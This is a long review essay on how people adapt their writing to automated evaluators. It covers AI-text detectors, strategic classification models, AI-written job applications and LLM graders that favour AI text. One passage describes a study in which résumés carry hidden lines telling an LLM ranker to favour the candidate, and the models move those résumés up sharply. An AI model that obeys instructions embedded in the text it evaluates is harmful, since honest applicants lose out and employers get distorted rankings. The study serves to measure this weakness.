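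Without any rewriting, Pangram flagged 14.9% of the 2023–2025 abstracts and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate was 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. These flags may be correct, since some authors probably used AI. Karr and colleagues point out that scores rise with long and academic words, which could disadvantage the humanities. But neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013 to 2015, so a simple bias against theologians' prose is unlikely to explain the gap.

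People's suspicions are less reliable than the software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. When an officer thought an essay was more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero had classed it that way only 68% of the time. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the essay and whether AI had written it. An honest applicant who sounds like a chatbot can therefore lose marks even where nobody uses a detector, as in that admissions office.

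### Weighing the harm

The argument for detectors is that many people break the rules. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI, and applicants signed a statement that they hadn't used it. In 2025, GPTZero still flagged 56% of them for at least one essay. If an admissions office ignores rule-breaking, it puts applicants who kept their word at a disadvantage.

How much to trust a flag depends on how common AI writing is. GPTZero flagged 29% of the essays in 2025. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of human essays, fewer than one in a hundred of those flags was wrong. In a class where only 1% of essays came from AI, nearly a quarter of the flags would be wrong at the same error rate, even if the detector caught every AI essay. A teacher can't tell from the score alone which case applies to her class.

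Karr and colleagues also found that software made to disguise AI text defeated both detectors almost every time. A student who openly uses AI to polish her work may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who cheats and hides it. The researchers recommend treating a score as weak evidence and considering it alongside drafts and the student's explanation of the work. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism-detection tools, also wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. This takes more of teachers' time, but it gives an innocent student a way to answer an accusation.

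Moderation filters are easier to defend, because a platform can't have a person check everything and some posts do serious harm. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people who promote eating disorders also use code words. Their followers understand the codes but outsiders don't, and when a platform bans one term, people replace it with another. If a platform allowed every code word, it would allow these videos as well as the sex educator's.

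That justifies having filters, but not careless ones. The journalists who uncovered TikTok's German word list told DW that it disproportionately affected terms associated with gay and transgender people, who then had to use odd spellings or say nothing. A platform can reduce this harm by telling people which rule they broke and having someone review appeals properly. TikTok rejected a video about avoiding misinformation even after Full Fact appealed. Freelance writers may not even get an appeal, since an editor who distrusts a submission can reject it without explanation.

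## When adaptation improves the writing and when it only raises the score

A student can raise an essay score by learning to argue better or by padding the essay. Her choice depends on how much each adds to the score for the work it takes. Computer scientists and economists have modeled this choice mathematically to work out what rule an evaluator should use when people will adapt to it.

### Announcing a rule

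*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between a "Jury", which first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who can then change what the Jury sees. The Contestant makes a change only if the benefit of acceptance outweighs the effort or expense of the change. Brückner and Scheffer had studied a similar game in 2011, in research on classifiers that face an adversary.

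Suppose a course should admit students whose honest essays would score at least 60, and students are willing to pad their essays to raise their scores by up to 10 points if that gets them in. If the pass mark is 60, everyone whose honest score is at least 50 gets in. If the pass mark is 70, the course admits exactly the students it should, but those with honest scores between 60 and 70 have to pad their essays to get in.

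Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best rule when costs are simple, as when parents who want their family to look like readers pay only for the extra books. With more complicated costs, finding the best rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about computation, that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can be intractable.

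This game treats every change as gaming, because the Jury's goal is to judge people as they were before they responded, so it can't represent a student who responds by learning to write.

### Study or padding

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for both improvement and changes that only raise the score. In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and chooses how much weight to give each one.

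Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's argument score and 1 to her length score, because someone with more to say writes more. An hour of padding adds 4 points to length and nothing to argument. If both scores have a weight of 1, study earns 3 points an hour and padding earns 4, so she pads. If argument has a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0.5, study earns 4.5 and padding 2, so she studies. She wants marks in both cases, but she improves her writing only under the second weighting.

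In this example, studying is the better way to raise the score whenever the weight on argument is more than one and a half times the weight on length. An evaluator could therefore favour study by weighting argument more heavily, or by ignoring length altogether. This no longer works if writers can also raise their argument score with a shortcut, such as memorising stock arguments that fit any topic. The table shows how much each activity adds to the score per hour if an hour of memorising adds 2.5 points to measured argument.

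| Weights (argument, length) | Study | Padding | Memorising | What the student does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | Pads |
| 2 and 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 | Memorises |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 | Memorises |
| 1 and 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | Studies |

Studying raises both features at once, though it isn't the fastest way to raise either, so the right balance of weights rewards studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site. The owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and customers, so the site should count both reviews and check-ins.

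### When no weights can help

Now suppose an hour of memorising adds 4 points to measured argument. Half an hour of memorising and a quarter of an hour of padding then raise each measure as much as an hour of study would, in fifteen minutes less, so the student can get a higher score by not studying, whatever the weights.

You can check an example like this one by dividing what study adds to each feature by what the best shortcut adds to it, then summing the results. If the sum is below 1, no weights can make study the best choice. Here the sum is 2/4 + 1/4 = 0.75. With the slower kind of memorising in the table, it is 2/2.5 + 1/4 = 1.05, just high enough for suitable weights to exist.

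In general, an evaluator can encourage an activity unless some mix of other activities produces the same features with less effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a more complicated formula doesn't get around this, because if any rule works in which a higher feature value never lowers the score, a simple weighted sum works too. Penalising implausibly high values, as ETS's detector for computer-generated nonsense does, wouldn't help in this example either, because the student could stop at the values an honest student would reach.

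The evaluator needs to add a measure that improves with study but not with shortcuts, such as how well the student answers questions about her essay in person. Better software can also make a shortcut less effective. The GPT-5-based scorer gave lower marks to answers with duplicated text, so padding an answer that way no longer helped.

### Giving less weight to what people can change

Even where people can only game a feature, the evaluator can choose how much they gain by it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study an evaluator who estimates a hidden quality from a feature that people can inflate. In their model,

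observed feature = natural level + m × weight × gaming ability

For a web page, the natural level is its real relevance, and gaming ability is its owner's skill at search engine optimization or willingness to pay for it. The number m measures how easily people in general can change the feature. The more weight the evaluator gives the feature, the more people inflate it.

If all page owners were equally good at gaming the score, the evaluator could subtract the same amount from every page's score and lose no information. Gaming does harm because owners differ in how well they do it, so a highly rated page may be relevant or may just have a skilled owner.

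Suppose quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and m is 1. An evaluator who learned from honest pages would give the feature a weight of 1. Once people respond to that weight, the average squared error is 1, the same as if the evaluator ignored the feature, even after correcting for the average amount of gaming. A weight of 0.68 cuts the error to about 0.32, and the best weight, 0.59, cuts it to 0.29.

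The best weight is hard to stick to. At 0.59, people game the feature less, so it becomes more reliable, and a fresh analysis of the data would suggest raising the weight to 0.74. If the evaluator raised it, the gaming would return. Frankel and Kartik conclude that the evaluator must commit to using the data less than will seem sensible afterwards. Competition makes this harder, because a college that deliberately underuses test scores may lose good students to colleges that don't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention or an agreement among competitors might be necessary.

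Their advice can also reverse if the evaluator values the ability to game the measure. For example, a student who is good at preparing for a test may also be good at preparing for later courses. Because the model treats all effort as gaming, it also does not account for the studying that a lower weight might discourage. An essay scorer therefore has reason to put less weight on length, but not necessarily on argument.

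### Retraining on adapted texts

An evaluator who doesn't know how people will respond can collect new texts and retrain. In the example above, a weight of 1 leads people to game heavily, and retraining lowers it to 0.5. People then game less, so the next round raises it to 0.8. The following rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo and colleagues formalised it in 2020, as *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) recounts. They call a rule stable if it is the right one for the data people produce in response to it, so that retraining no longer changes it. A weight of 0.68 is stable. An evaluator who only retrains will never settle on 0.59, which is more accurate but not stable.

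Retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues found that it does under certain conditions, roughly that people don't respond too strongly to changes in the rule. If m is 3 instead of 1 in the same example, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13 forever.

A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) had the same problem with a rule based on three behaviours. The rule's squared error was 0.27 without gaming and 3,961 once people gamed it. The error under gaming was 626, 4,332 and 619 in the next three rounds of retraining, and 11,612 after 1,000 rounds. People gamed whichever behaviour the rule rewarded, and when retraining shifted the weight to another, they gamed that instead. The weight on the first behaviour went from 3.04 to 0.06, then to 3.11 and 0.12, and the second behaviour gained weight whenever the first lost it.

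A rule can also match the outcomes it causes and still predict badly. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that such a rule can have the largest possible error. Suppose a site predicts that every new article has a 50% chance of becoming popular, and this rating leads half of them to succeed. The prediction is right on average but doesn't help tell which articles will succeed. If the site had predicted success for all of them and promoted them accordingly, they might all have succeeded, making every prediction correct.

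*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that institutions should stay continuously engaged with the effects of their systems instead of looking for an equilibrium. They can do both. Mathematical analysis can help them predict when repeatedly retraining a scorer will cycle without settling, but every student might still pad their essays for a stable scorer, and someone has to read the essays to find out.

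### When adapting costs some people more

In the example with a pass mark of 70, the evaluator made no mistakes because every student could add up to 10 points by padding. Now suppose students with coaches can add 10 points and students without them can add only 4. With a pass mark of 70, the evaluator wrongly rejects uncoached students whose honest scores are between 60 and 66. With a pass mark of 64, it wrongly admits coached students whose honest scores are between 54 and 60. Any pass mark between 64 and 70 produces both errors.

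Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern holds generally in their model. When one group can adapt more easily than the other, any sensible rule that treats both groups alike can wrongly accept people only from the advantaged group and wrongly reject people only from the disadvantaged one.

Subsidizing the disadvantaged group's adaptation can leave that group worse off. In one worked example from Hu and colleagues, the evaluator pays 44% of the group's costs, then raises the bar from about 0.40 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the subsidy, it judged every member of the group correctly. Afterwards it wrongly rejects some members, and those it accepts pay more than before, even with the subsidy. The higher bar also leaves the advantaged group worse off, so only the evaluator gains. Hu and colleagues say an evaluator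 can avoid this by continuing to accept the same people when it introduces a subsidy. A testing company that offered free coaching and then raised its pass mark could cause the same harm.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the "social burden", which is what qualified people have to spend to get accepted. They prove that this burden always rises when an evaluator becomes more accurate by raising its threshold to counter gaming. Woodfield, the job applicant who needed the phrase "HR Services", faced a small burden of this kind.

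The burden of adapting can be unequal even if the same change takes everyone the same effort. Suppose an employer treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. A careful applicant who isn't a native speaker may still make some, so she has more to correct to meet the employer's standard than an equally careful native speaker. Under fairly general conditions, raising the standard widens the gap between their burdens.

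Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so raising the cutoff increased the burden more for Black borrowers. The researchers assumed a cost for each extra point instead of measuring what people spent, so the data support the gap in scores but not the size of the burden. They recommend a cutoff between the one that ignores gaming and the one that guards against it most fully.

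### Applicants with better language models

With an LLM, adapting a résumé takes almost no effort, but some applicants have better models than others. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) asked several models to improve résumés without adding facts, then scored the results with an open-source program that compares the words in a résumé and a job posting. For a product manager job, the stronger models raised the scores of résumés from people in a different occupation to about the level of unedited résumés from product managers. Weaker models made little difference, and some résumés scored lower after editing.

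The researchers also noticed that a second rewrite changed a résumé much less than the first, so they based a remedy on this in which the employer has its own LLM rewrite every résumé and counts whichever version scores higher. Applicants who have already used a good model gain little, while those who haven't may gain a lot.

They tested this on 520 résumés, randomly assigning half to applicants who could use GPT-4o and half to applicants with no LLM. The simulated employer set a strict threshold to avoid accepting unqualified people. For the project manager's job, it accepted 11% of qualified applicants, and the two groups' acceptance rates differed by 10 percentage points. With the extra rewrite, it accepted 14%, and the gap fell to 5 points. When the second group used GPT-4o mini, the gap was 4 points before the extra rewrite and 3 after it. The unfairness of LLM use therefore depends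 on how far free models lag behind paid ones.

"Qualified" here meant only that a person's résumé came from the right occupation, and the scorer matched words, so the test can't show whether employers would hire better people. The remedy also makes the employer responsible for text the applicant never wrote. Cohen and colleagues found no invented facts in the rewrites they inspected, but they didn't inspect them all. If the employer's model added a false qualification, an honest applicant could get an interview because of a claim she never made.

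### Secret or published criteria

Hardt and colleagues object to keeping an evaluator's rule secret to prevent gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, which left authors outside those groups with less information about the same software.

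The study example suggests that evaluators should announce their weights when those weights make studying the best choice, because a student who doesn't know them may pad by mistake. If shortcuts raise the score more for the same effort, publishing the criteria teaches more people to use them, as happened with Loughran and McDonald's list of negative words. Evaluators with the weakest proxies are therefore the most tempted to keep them secret.

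Publishing the criterion and hiding the proxies helps only if the score rewards the criterion. For example, telling students that argument matters, but not that the software measures length, misleads those who believe it if the score doesn't reward argument. This is Perelman's complaint about what ETS told GRE candidates.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) analyses another kind of partial disclosure, in which the evaluator publishes a set of possible rules that includes the real one. For example, the evaluator could announce that essays will be scored with one of five sets of weights. People then have to prepare for rules that may not apply, which can make gaming less attractive. But choosing the best set to publish is computationally hard in general, and a student without a coach may find five formulas even more confusing than one.

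### When people guess wrongly

Most of these models assume that people know the rule and respond to it as well as possible, but real writers often don't. In the caption experiment, people wrote longer captions for ChatGPT than for human graders, even though the human graders rewarded length more.

In the example where argument has a weight of 2 and length has a weight of 0.5, a student who wrongly believes the weights are equal will pad her writing. She earns 2 points an hour when she could have earned 4.5 by studying. The evaluator has chosen good weights, but the student's writing doesn't improve because she doesn't know what they are.

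Wrong guesses do more harm when the evaluator has raised the pass mark in anticipation of gaming. If the pass mark is 70, a student who deserves a place but would score 65 without padding has to pad to get in. If nobody has told her this, the evaluator rejects her. Milli and colleagues recognise that people learn a rule gradually, and suggest raising the pass mark gradually too. This protects people while knowledge of the rule spreads, but those who learn it last are still harmed the most.

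Models in which adapting takes some people more time or money than others can account fairly well for a lack of information, since finding out the rule also takes time or money. But they don't explain why someone would make a confident mistake. For example, a nurse who plays down her warmth for an AI may be putting in effort that lowers her score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect it, and cites other research on people who misperceive the rule.

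Even the model for LLM-edited résumés has this difficulty. Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants don't know the employer's scoring program but still submit whichever version of their résumé it would score higher. Some applicants could test the versions on a similar program, but others would have to guess.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and deliberately allowed for errors in their assumptions. It beat a standard classifier even when their estimates of how hard it was for spammers to adapt were far off and spammers gamed the system only a little. But spammers have a clear aim and plenty of chances to learn what gets through. The test covered errors about how much people would game the system, which are easier to allow for than people adapting in the wrong direction.

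Retraining avoids some of this problem because it uses what people wrote, whatever they believed. It still needs reliable human judgments of the new texts, and it can't make up for the effort people have wasted.

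## What happens when everyone adapts

A tactic that helps one writer may stop helping once so many writers use it that it no longer sets anyone apart, a state called saturation. Saturation can make a ranking more accurate if the tactic only distorted the scores. But if evaluators learned something from seeing who used the tactic, they lose that information.

### Four texts and one style

Suppose software scores each text by its merit plus half its style, where style means features readers don't value, such as formulaic phrasing. The table shows four texts and their scores in three situations.

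| Text | Merit | Style | Score at first | Score if all have style 4 | Score if B, C and D have style 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

At first B wins, although A has more merit. If all four texts have style 4, each gets 2 points for it, and they rank by merit again. But every text now carries the style, including A, which had none. D's writer has no reason to cut back from 6 to 4. If the other writers match D's 6 instead, the scores are 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the ranking is the same but the texts carry even more of the style.

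The result changes if only some writers can adopt the style. In the last column, A's writer doesn't know the trick or can't afford the tool, so A, the best text, ties for last place. If only A's writer adopted style 4, A would win with 8 points. Partial adoption can therefore make the ranking better or worse, depending on who adopts the style.

### Ten résumés and one trick

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as more applicants use the same trick. They had two LLMs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, rank ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Then they added a line to some of the résumés that either praised the candidate or told the model to favour the candidate, without adding any qualifications.

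In the main test, all ten candidates had five years' experience. When only one résumé had the added line, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved it up about four places, whether the line was praise or an instruction. The average rank among ten is 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5, and the line took a typical résumé almost to the top. GPT-4o-mini moved it up only 0.6 places for praise but 2.4 for an instruction.

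With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank as more résumés included the line, nearing zero when about 80% did. The gains in *C-SEO Bench* similarly shrank when competing documents used the same method. Some of this decline is arithmetic. If the line always lifts a résumé above those without it, and eight of the ten résumés use it, those eight share the top eight places and gain an average of only one place.

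Even then, nobody would want to stop. If seven other applicants use the line, someone who refuses shares the bottom three places, with an average rank of 9. If she joins them, her average rank improves to 4.5, the same 4.5-place gain she would have had as the only one using it. Those who use the line now have almost no advantage over their original ranking, but honest applicants still fall behind.

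Real applicant pools seem far from the point where everyone uses hidden text, since only about 1% of the résumés in hireEZ's data contained it. If the trick works on an employer's system, it should help most now, while few applicants use it.

Baxi and colleagues also tested a pool of five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years' experience. They conclude that weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which understates one of their results. With the instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved less experienced candidates up by an average of 6.5 places. Their average rank without it can't have been worse than 8, so they must have averaged about 1.5 or better with it, ahead of nearly all the more experienced candidates. Praise had a smaller effect, improving their rank in only 41% of trials. GPT-4o-mini moved them up by 2.6 places for an instruction and not at all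 for praise.

The experiment covered one job, and the candidates differed in quality only by years of experience. Newer models and real hiring systems may respond differently. In any ranking, candidates can't all move up by adapting, but the size of the initial gain will vary from one ranking to another.

### When a letter no longer shows effort

In the example of the four texts, the software could measure merit directly. Employers often can't, so they rely on signals. In economics, a signal is an observable sign of a hidden quality that takes less effort or money to produce for people who have the quality. Michael Spence set out the theory for job markets in 1973. A programmer who understands a job can quickly write a specific proposal for it, while one who doesn't would need much longer and may send a generic one. The employer can therefore learn something about the programmer from the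 proposal, even though the job involves no letter-writing.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM score a large share of the proposals, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. They also measured how long freelancers took to apply after opening a job post.

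Before ChatGPT, a freelancer's proposals scored higher when she spent more time on them. Among freelancers who got the job, those with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. A score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By the last four months of the data, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85, and scores no longer predicted five-star ratings.

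In April 2023, the platform gave some paying members a button that wrote proposals for them. These AI-written proposals averaged 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that freelancers spent more time on tended to score lower. The spread of scores across the site grew, so the proposals had not all become alike. Employers could still tell proposals apart, but they could learn less about the freelancers from the differences.

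Employers also had much more to read. After ChatGPT's release, the average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and the average proposal grew from 89 words to 111, which raised the total from about 2,600 words per job to about 7,000. Employers may have paid less attention to tailoring because they were skimming, but that doesn't explain why tailoring stopped predicting good work.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mostly on price. Employers were barely worse off, because they paid less.

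These figures describe a market in which proposals carry no information at all. In the real one, employers still gave them some weight.

### What employers used instead

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same button using 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post, so their results don't depend on an LLM's judgement. Only members on certain plans could use the button, so the researchers could compare changes in those members' letters with changes in other people's.

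Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, with the largest increase among people who had previously tailored their letters least. Members with access may also have received more callbacks, measured here as private messages from employers, but that result did not hold up under the researchers' checks.

Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51.8%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the button and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used the button, so freelancers who tailored their letters by hand probably got less credit for it too. Some of the letters written without the button may also have come from ChatGPT. The market-wide figures compare the site before and after the launch, without an unaffected market as a control, and GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the button may not account for the whole decline.

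Employers relied more on freelancers' track records. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which reflects past reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no clear change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or the pay. That is reassuring for employers, but the jobs may have gone to different freelancers, and newcomers with no reviews have the most to lose when employers rely more on reputation.

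Effort may still help in ways that these tailoring scores don't measure. Freelancers submitted more than 75% of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button. The average chance of a job offer was 0.44%, and when the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance was 0.29 percentage points higher. But freelancers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, so the extra editing may not have caused the difference.

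Both studies examined the same button on Freelancer.com. Their agreement makes the result there more convincing, but it doesn't show that cover letters have lost as much value elsewhere.

### Writing help that raised hiring

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In June and July 2021, an online job market randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers software that suggested corrections as they wrote their profiles, which served as résumés. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports that employers hired jobseekers with the software 8% more often. About 3.1% of the other group found work in their first month, so the gain was roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Among people who found work, those with the software also earned 10% more an hour.

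The researchers compare two explanations for why good writing helps jobseekers. On the "signaling view", good writing suggests that the writer is capable, so software that improves weak writers' prose should lead employers to hire people who disappoint them. On the "clarity view", good writing helps employers understand what a jobseeker can do. Employers did not seem disappointed. In the paper's first version (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), employers' private ratings of workers from the two groups were 8.84 and 8.835 out of 10.

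This is weaker support for the clarity view than it looks. The software produced only about 8 extra hires for every 100 that would have happened anyway. If those extra workers had been rated a full point lower, the group's average rating would have fallen by only 0.07, which is about the size of the estimate's standard error. The ratings make it unlikely that the extra workers were far worse, but they can't rule out that they were moderately worse.

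The results can be consistent with those from Freelancer.com because the tools did different things. The 2021 software corrected errors and suggested clearer phrasing, but jobseekers still had to supply the content. They also used the same profile for every application, so it couldn't show that they had read a particular job post. The Freelancer.com button produced the job-specific detail that employers had taken as evidence of effort.

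The studies also answer different questions. The 2021 experiment shows what help does for an individual, because it compared people with and without help in a market where they competed with many established workers who had not received it. Wiles and colleagues say their results describe only a "partial equilibrium", meaning that the results don't show how the whole market would adjust.

If everyone had the software, applicants would lose any advantage that came only from looking better than their rivals. Employers could still benefit from clearer résumés, because a clear résumé helps them understand an applicant's experience even when all the others are just as clear. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected more powerful tools to "ruin" writing as a signal.

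### The cost of standing out

When a signal becomes easier to produce, strong applicants may produce more of it to keep it informative. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that this can leave them worse off even if employers still identify them correctly.

Suppose being recognised as a strong applicant is worth 10 hours of work. Without AI, each page of a work sample takes a strong applicant 2 hours and a weak one 5. A strong applicant can then set themselves apart by writing two pages in 4 hours, because a weak applicant would need 10 hours to write as much, which is all that the recognition is worth.

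Suppose AI cuts the time per page to half an hour for the strong applicant and one hour for the weak one. It now takes ten pages to discourage the weak applicant, and the strong one spends five hours writing them. She spends less time on each page than before but more time overall, and the employer receives ten pages to learn what two used to show. If AI made the pages equally quick for both applicants to write, no number of pages would separate them. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of careers, where the most able workers work harder than before unless AI is very cheap.

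Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, extend Frankel and Kartik's point that gaming does harm because people differ in how well they do it. As applicants' skill at polishing their materials grows more unequal, the best hiring rule moves toward using only their records. While the materials still have some value, an employer can hire people with strong records directly and let some of the others compete through written work, so most applicants don't have to write anything.

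Employers may keep asking for letters after the letters stop being useful, because applicants do the work of writing them. Qian and Yu show that the wasted effort can approach the whole value of the jobs to applicants. They assume that, among people with similar records, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job, which is reasonable for surgeons but not for copywriters.

A rule based on records still leaves newcomers with little to show. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that tests that prohibit AI may restore some of the lost information. It also cites research in which applicants chose between an AI and a human evaluator. Stronger and weaker applicants chose differently, so the choice itself was informative. A supervised test takes more of an employer's time than a letter does, but it lets a freelancer with no reviews show what she can do.

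## When AI evaluators prefer AI-written text

An AI evaluator is an LLM that grades, ranks or selects texts. For example, an employer who receives hundreds of polished, AI-written applications may use one to sort them. Several studies have found that AI evaluators choose AI-written text more often than people do.

AI evaluators could be right to prefer AI-written text, because it is often clearer than the text it replaces. The preference is a bias only if the AI text is no better. An evaluator might favour its own text over equally good text from others, which is called self-preference, or it might favour AI text in general, whichever model wrote it. In the first case, a job applicant needs to know which model the employer uses; otherwise, the applicant can use any good model.

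To tell whether AI evaluators prefer AI-written text because they are biased or because it is better, researchers have given human and AI writers the same facts, adjusted for measurable features of style, asked people which version is better, and used questions with known answers. None of these methods holds quality completely constant.

### Résumés with a new summary

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were widely used. They removed the summary at the top of each one and had nine models each write a replacement from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

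The researchers measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model picked its own summary, minus the share in which it picked the human one. After they adjusted for quality, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the abstract, which gave a range of 68% to 88%.

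Both summaries described the same candidate's qualifications, but one could still be better written. Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, but none of these measures can reliably detect whether a summary is vague or convincing. The human summaries also ranged from 3 to 1,216 words, while the models had to stay between about 32 and 84, and it isn't bias for an evaluator to prefer a full summary to a three-word fragment.

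The researchers also asked 18 people to judge 30 pairs each. Even where people preferred the human summary, the three models in this test consistently picked their own. This is better evidence of bias, though the check was small, with only three people judging each pair. The bias was weaker when the models edited the human summaries instead of writing their own, but most models still had it.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. They entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the evaluator, which then chose four of the ten entries. Entries with the evaluator's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. If these figures are ratios, 60% means that those entries took about 2.5 of the four places, rather than the two expected if the evaluator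 had no preference. If they are differences in percentage points, the advantage is larger.

The simulation compared the evaluator's summaries only with human ones, so it doesn't show that an applicant gains more from using the employer's model than from using a rival one. To test this, the researchers had three models compare their own summaries with each other's. The table shows the gap in percentage points before any adjustment for quality. A negative number means the evaluator preferred the other model's text.

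| Evaluator | Own text against GPT-4o's | Own text against DeepSeek-V3's | Own text against Llama 3.3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | −39 | +45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +28 | – | +69 |
| Llama 3.3 | +2 | −7 | – |

DeepSeek-V3's summaries won all four comparisons that included them, even when another model was judging. That looks more like a shared preference for its summaries than self-preference by each of the three models. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own text by 12 to 15.5 points, GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's text over its own, and Llama 3.3 had little preference. Relative to human judgements of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant self-preference.

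### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The gap between its preference for its own text and for human text fell from 82 points to 61 for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3, and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. They also tried a majority vote between the evaluator and two small models with little bias, which cut the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. The paper's introduction gives the reductions as 17% to 63%, but its table includes one of 71%.

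The vote is less impressive than it looks because random votes would also reduce the bias. Adding two coin tosses to a panel with GPT-4o would halve its bias from 82 points to 41, but make the panel worse at recognising a good summary. The small models reduced the bias more than coins would, but the researchers didn't measure whether the panel chose better summaries. An instruction to ignore the source takes almost no effort and doesn't have this drawback, though most of the bias remained with two of the three models.

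### A shared taste

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five models as both writers and evaluators. The models wrote descriptions of 109 products, abstracts for 100 scientific papers and plot summaries for 250 films. Each model then chose between an AI-written text and a human one, as if recommending a purchase or a paper. The researchers also asked people to choose, and counted the models' preference for AI text as bias only where it was stronger than people's.

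| Item | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for abstracts and mixed for films. But the human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and the researchers call them preliminary. The film test also controls poorly for content, because the models received only a title and year and had to write the plot from memory. A model's summary could therefore describe different events from the human one.

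The same five models wrote the AI text and served as evaluators, so the data can also separate self-preference from a general preference for AI text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) adjusted for each writer's overall popularity among the evaluators and each evaluator's overall preference for AI text, then tested for any remaining self-preference. For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

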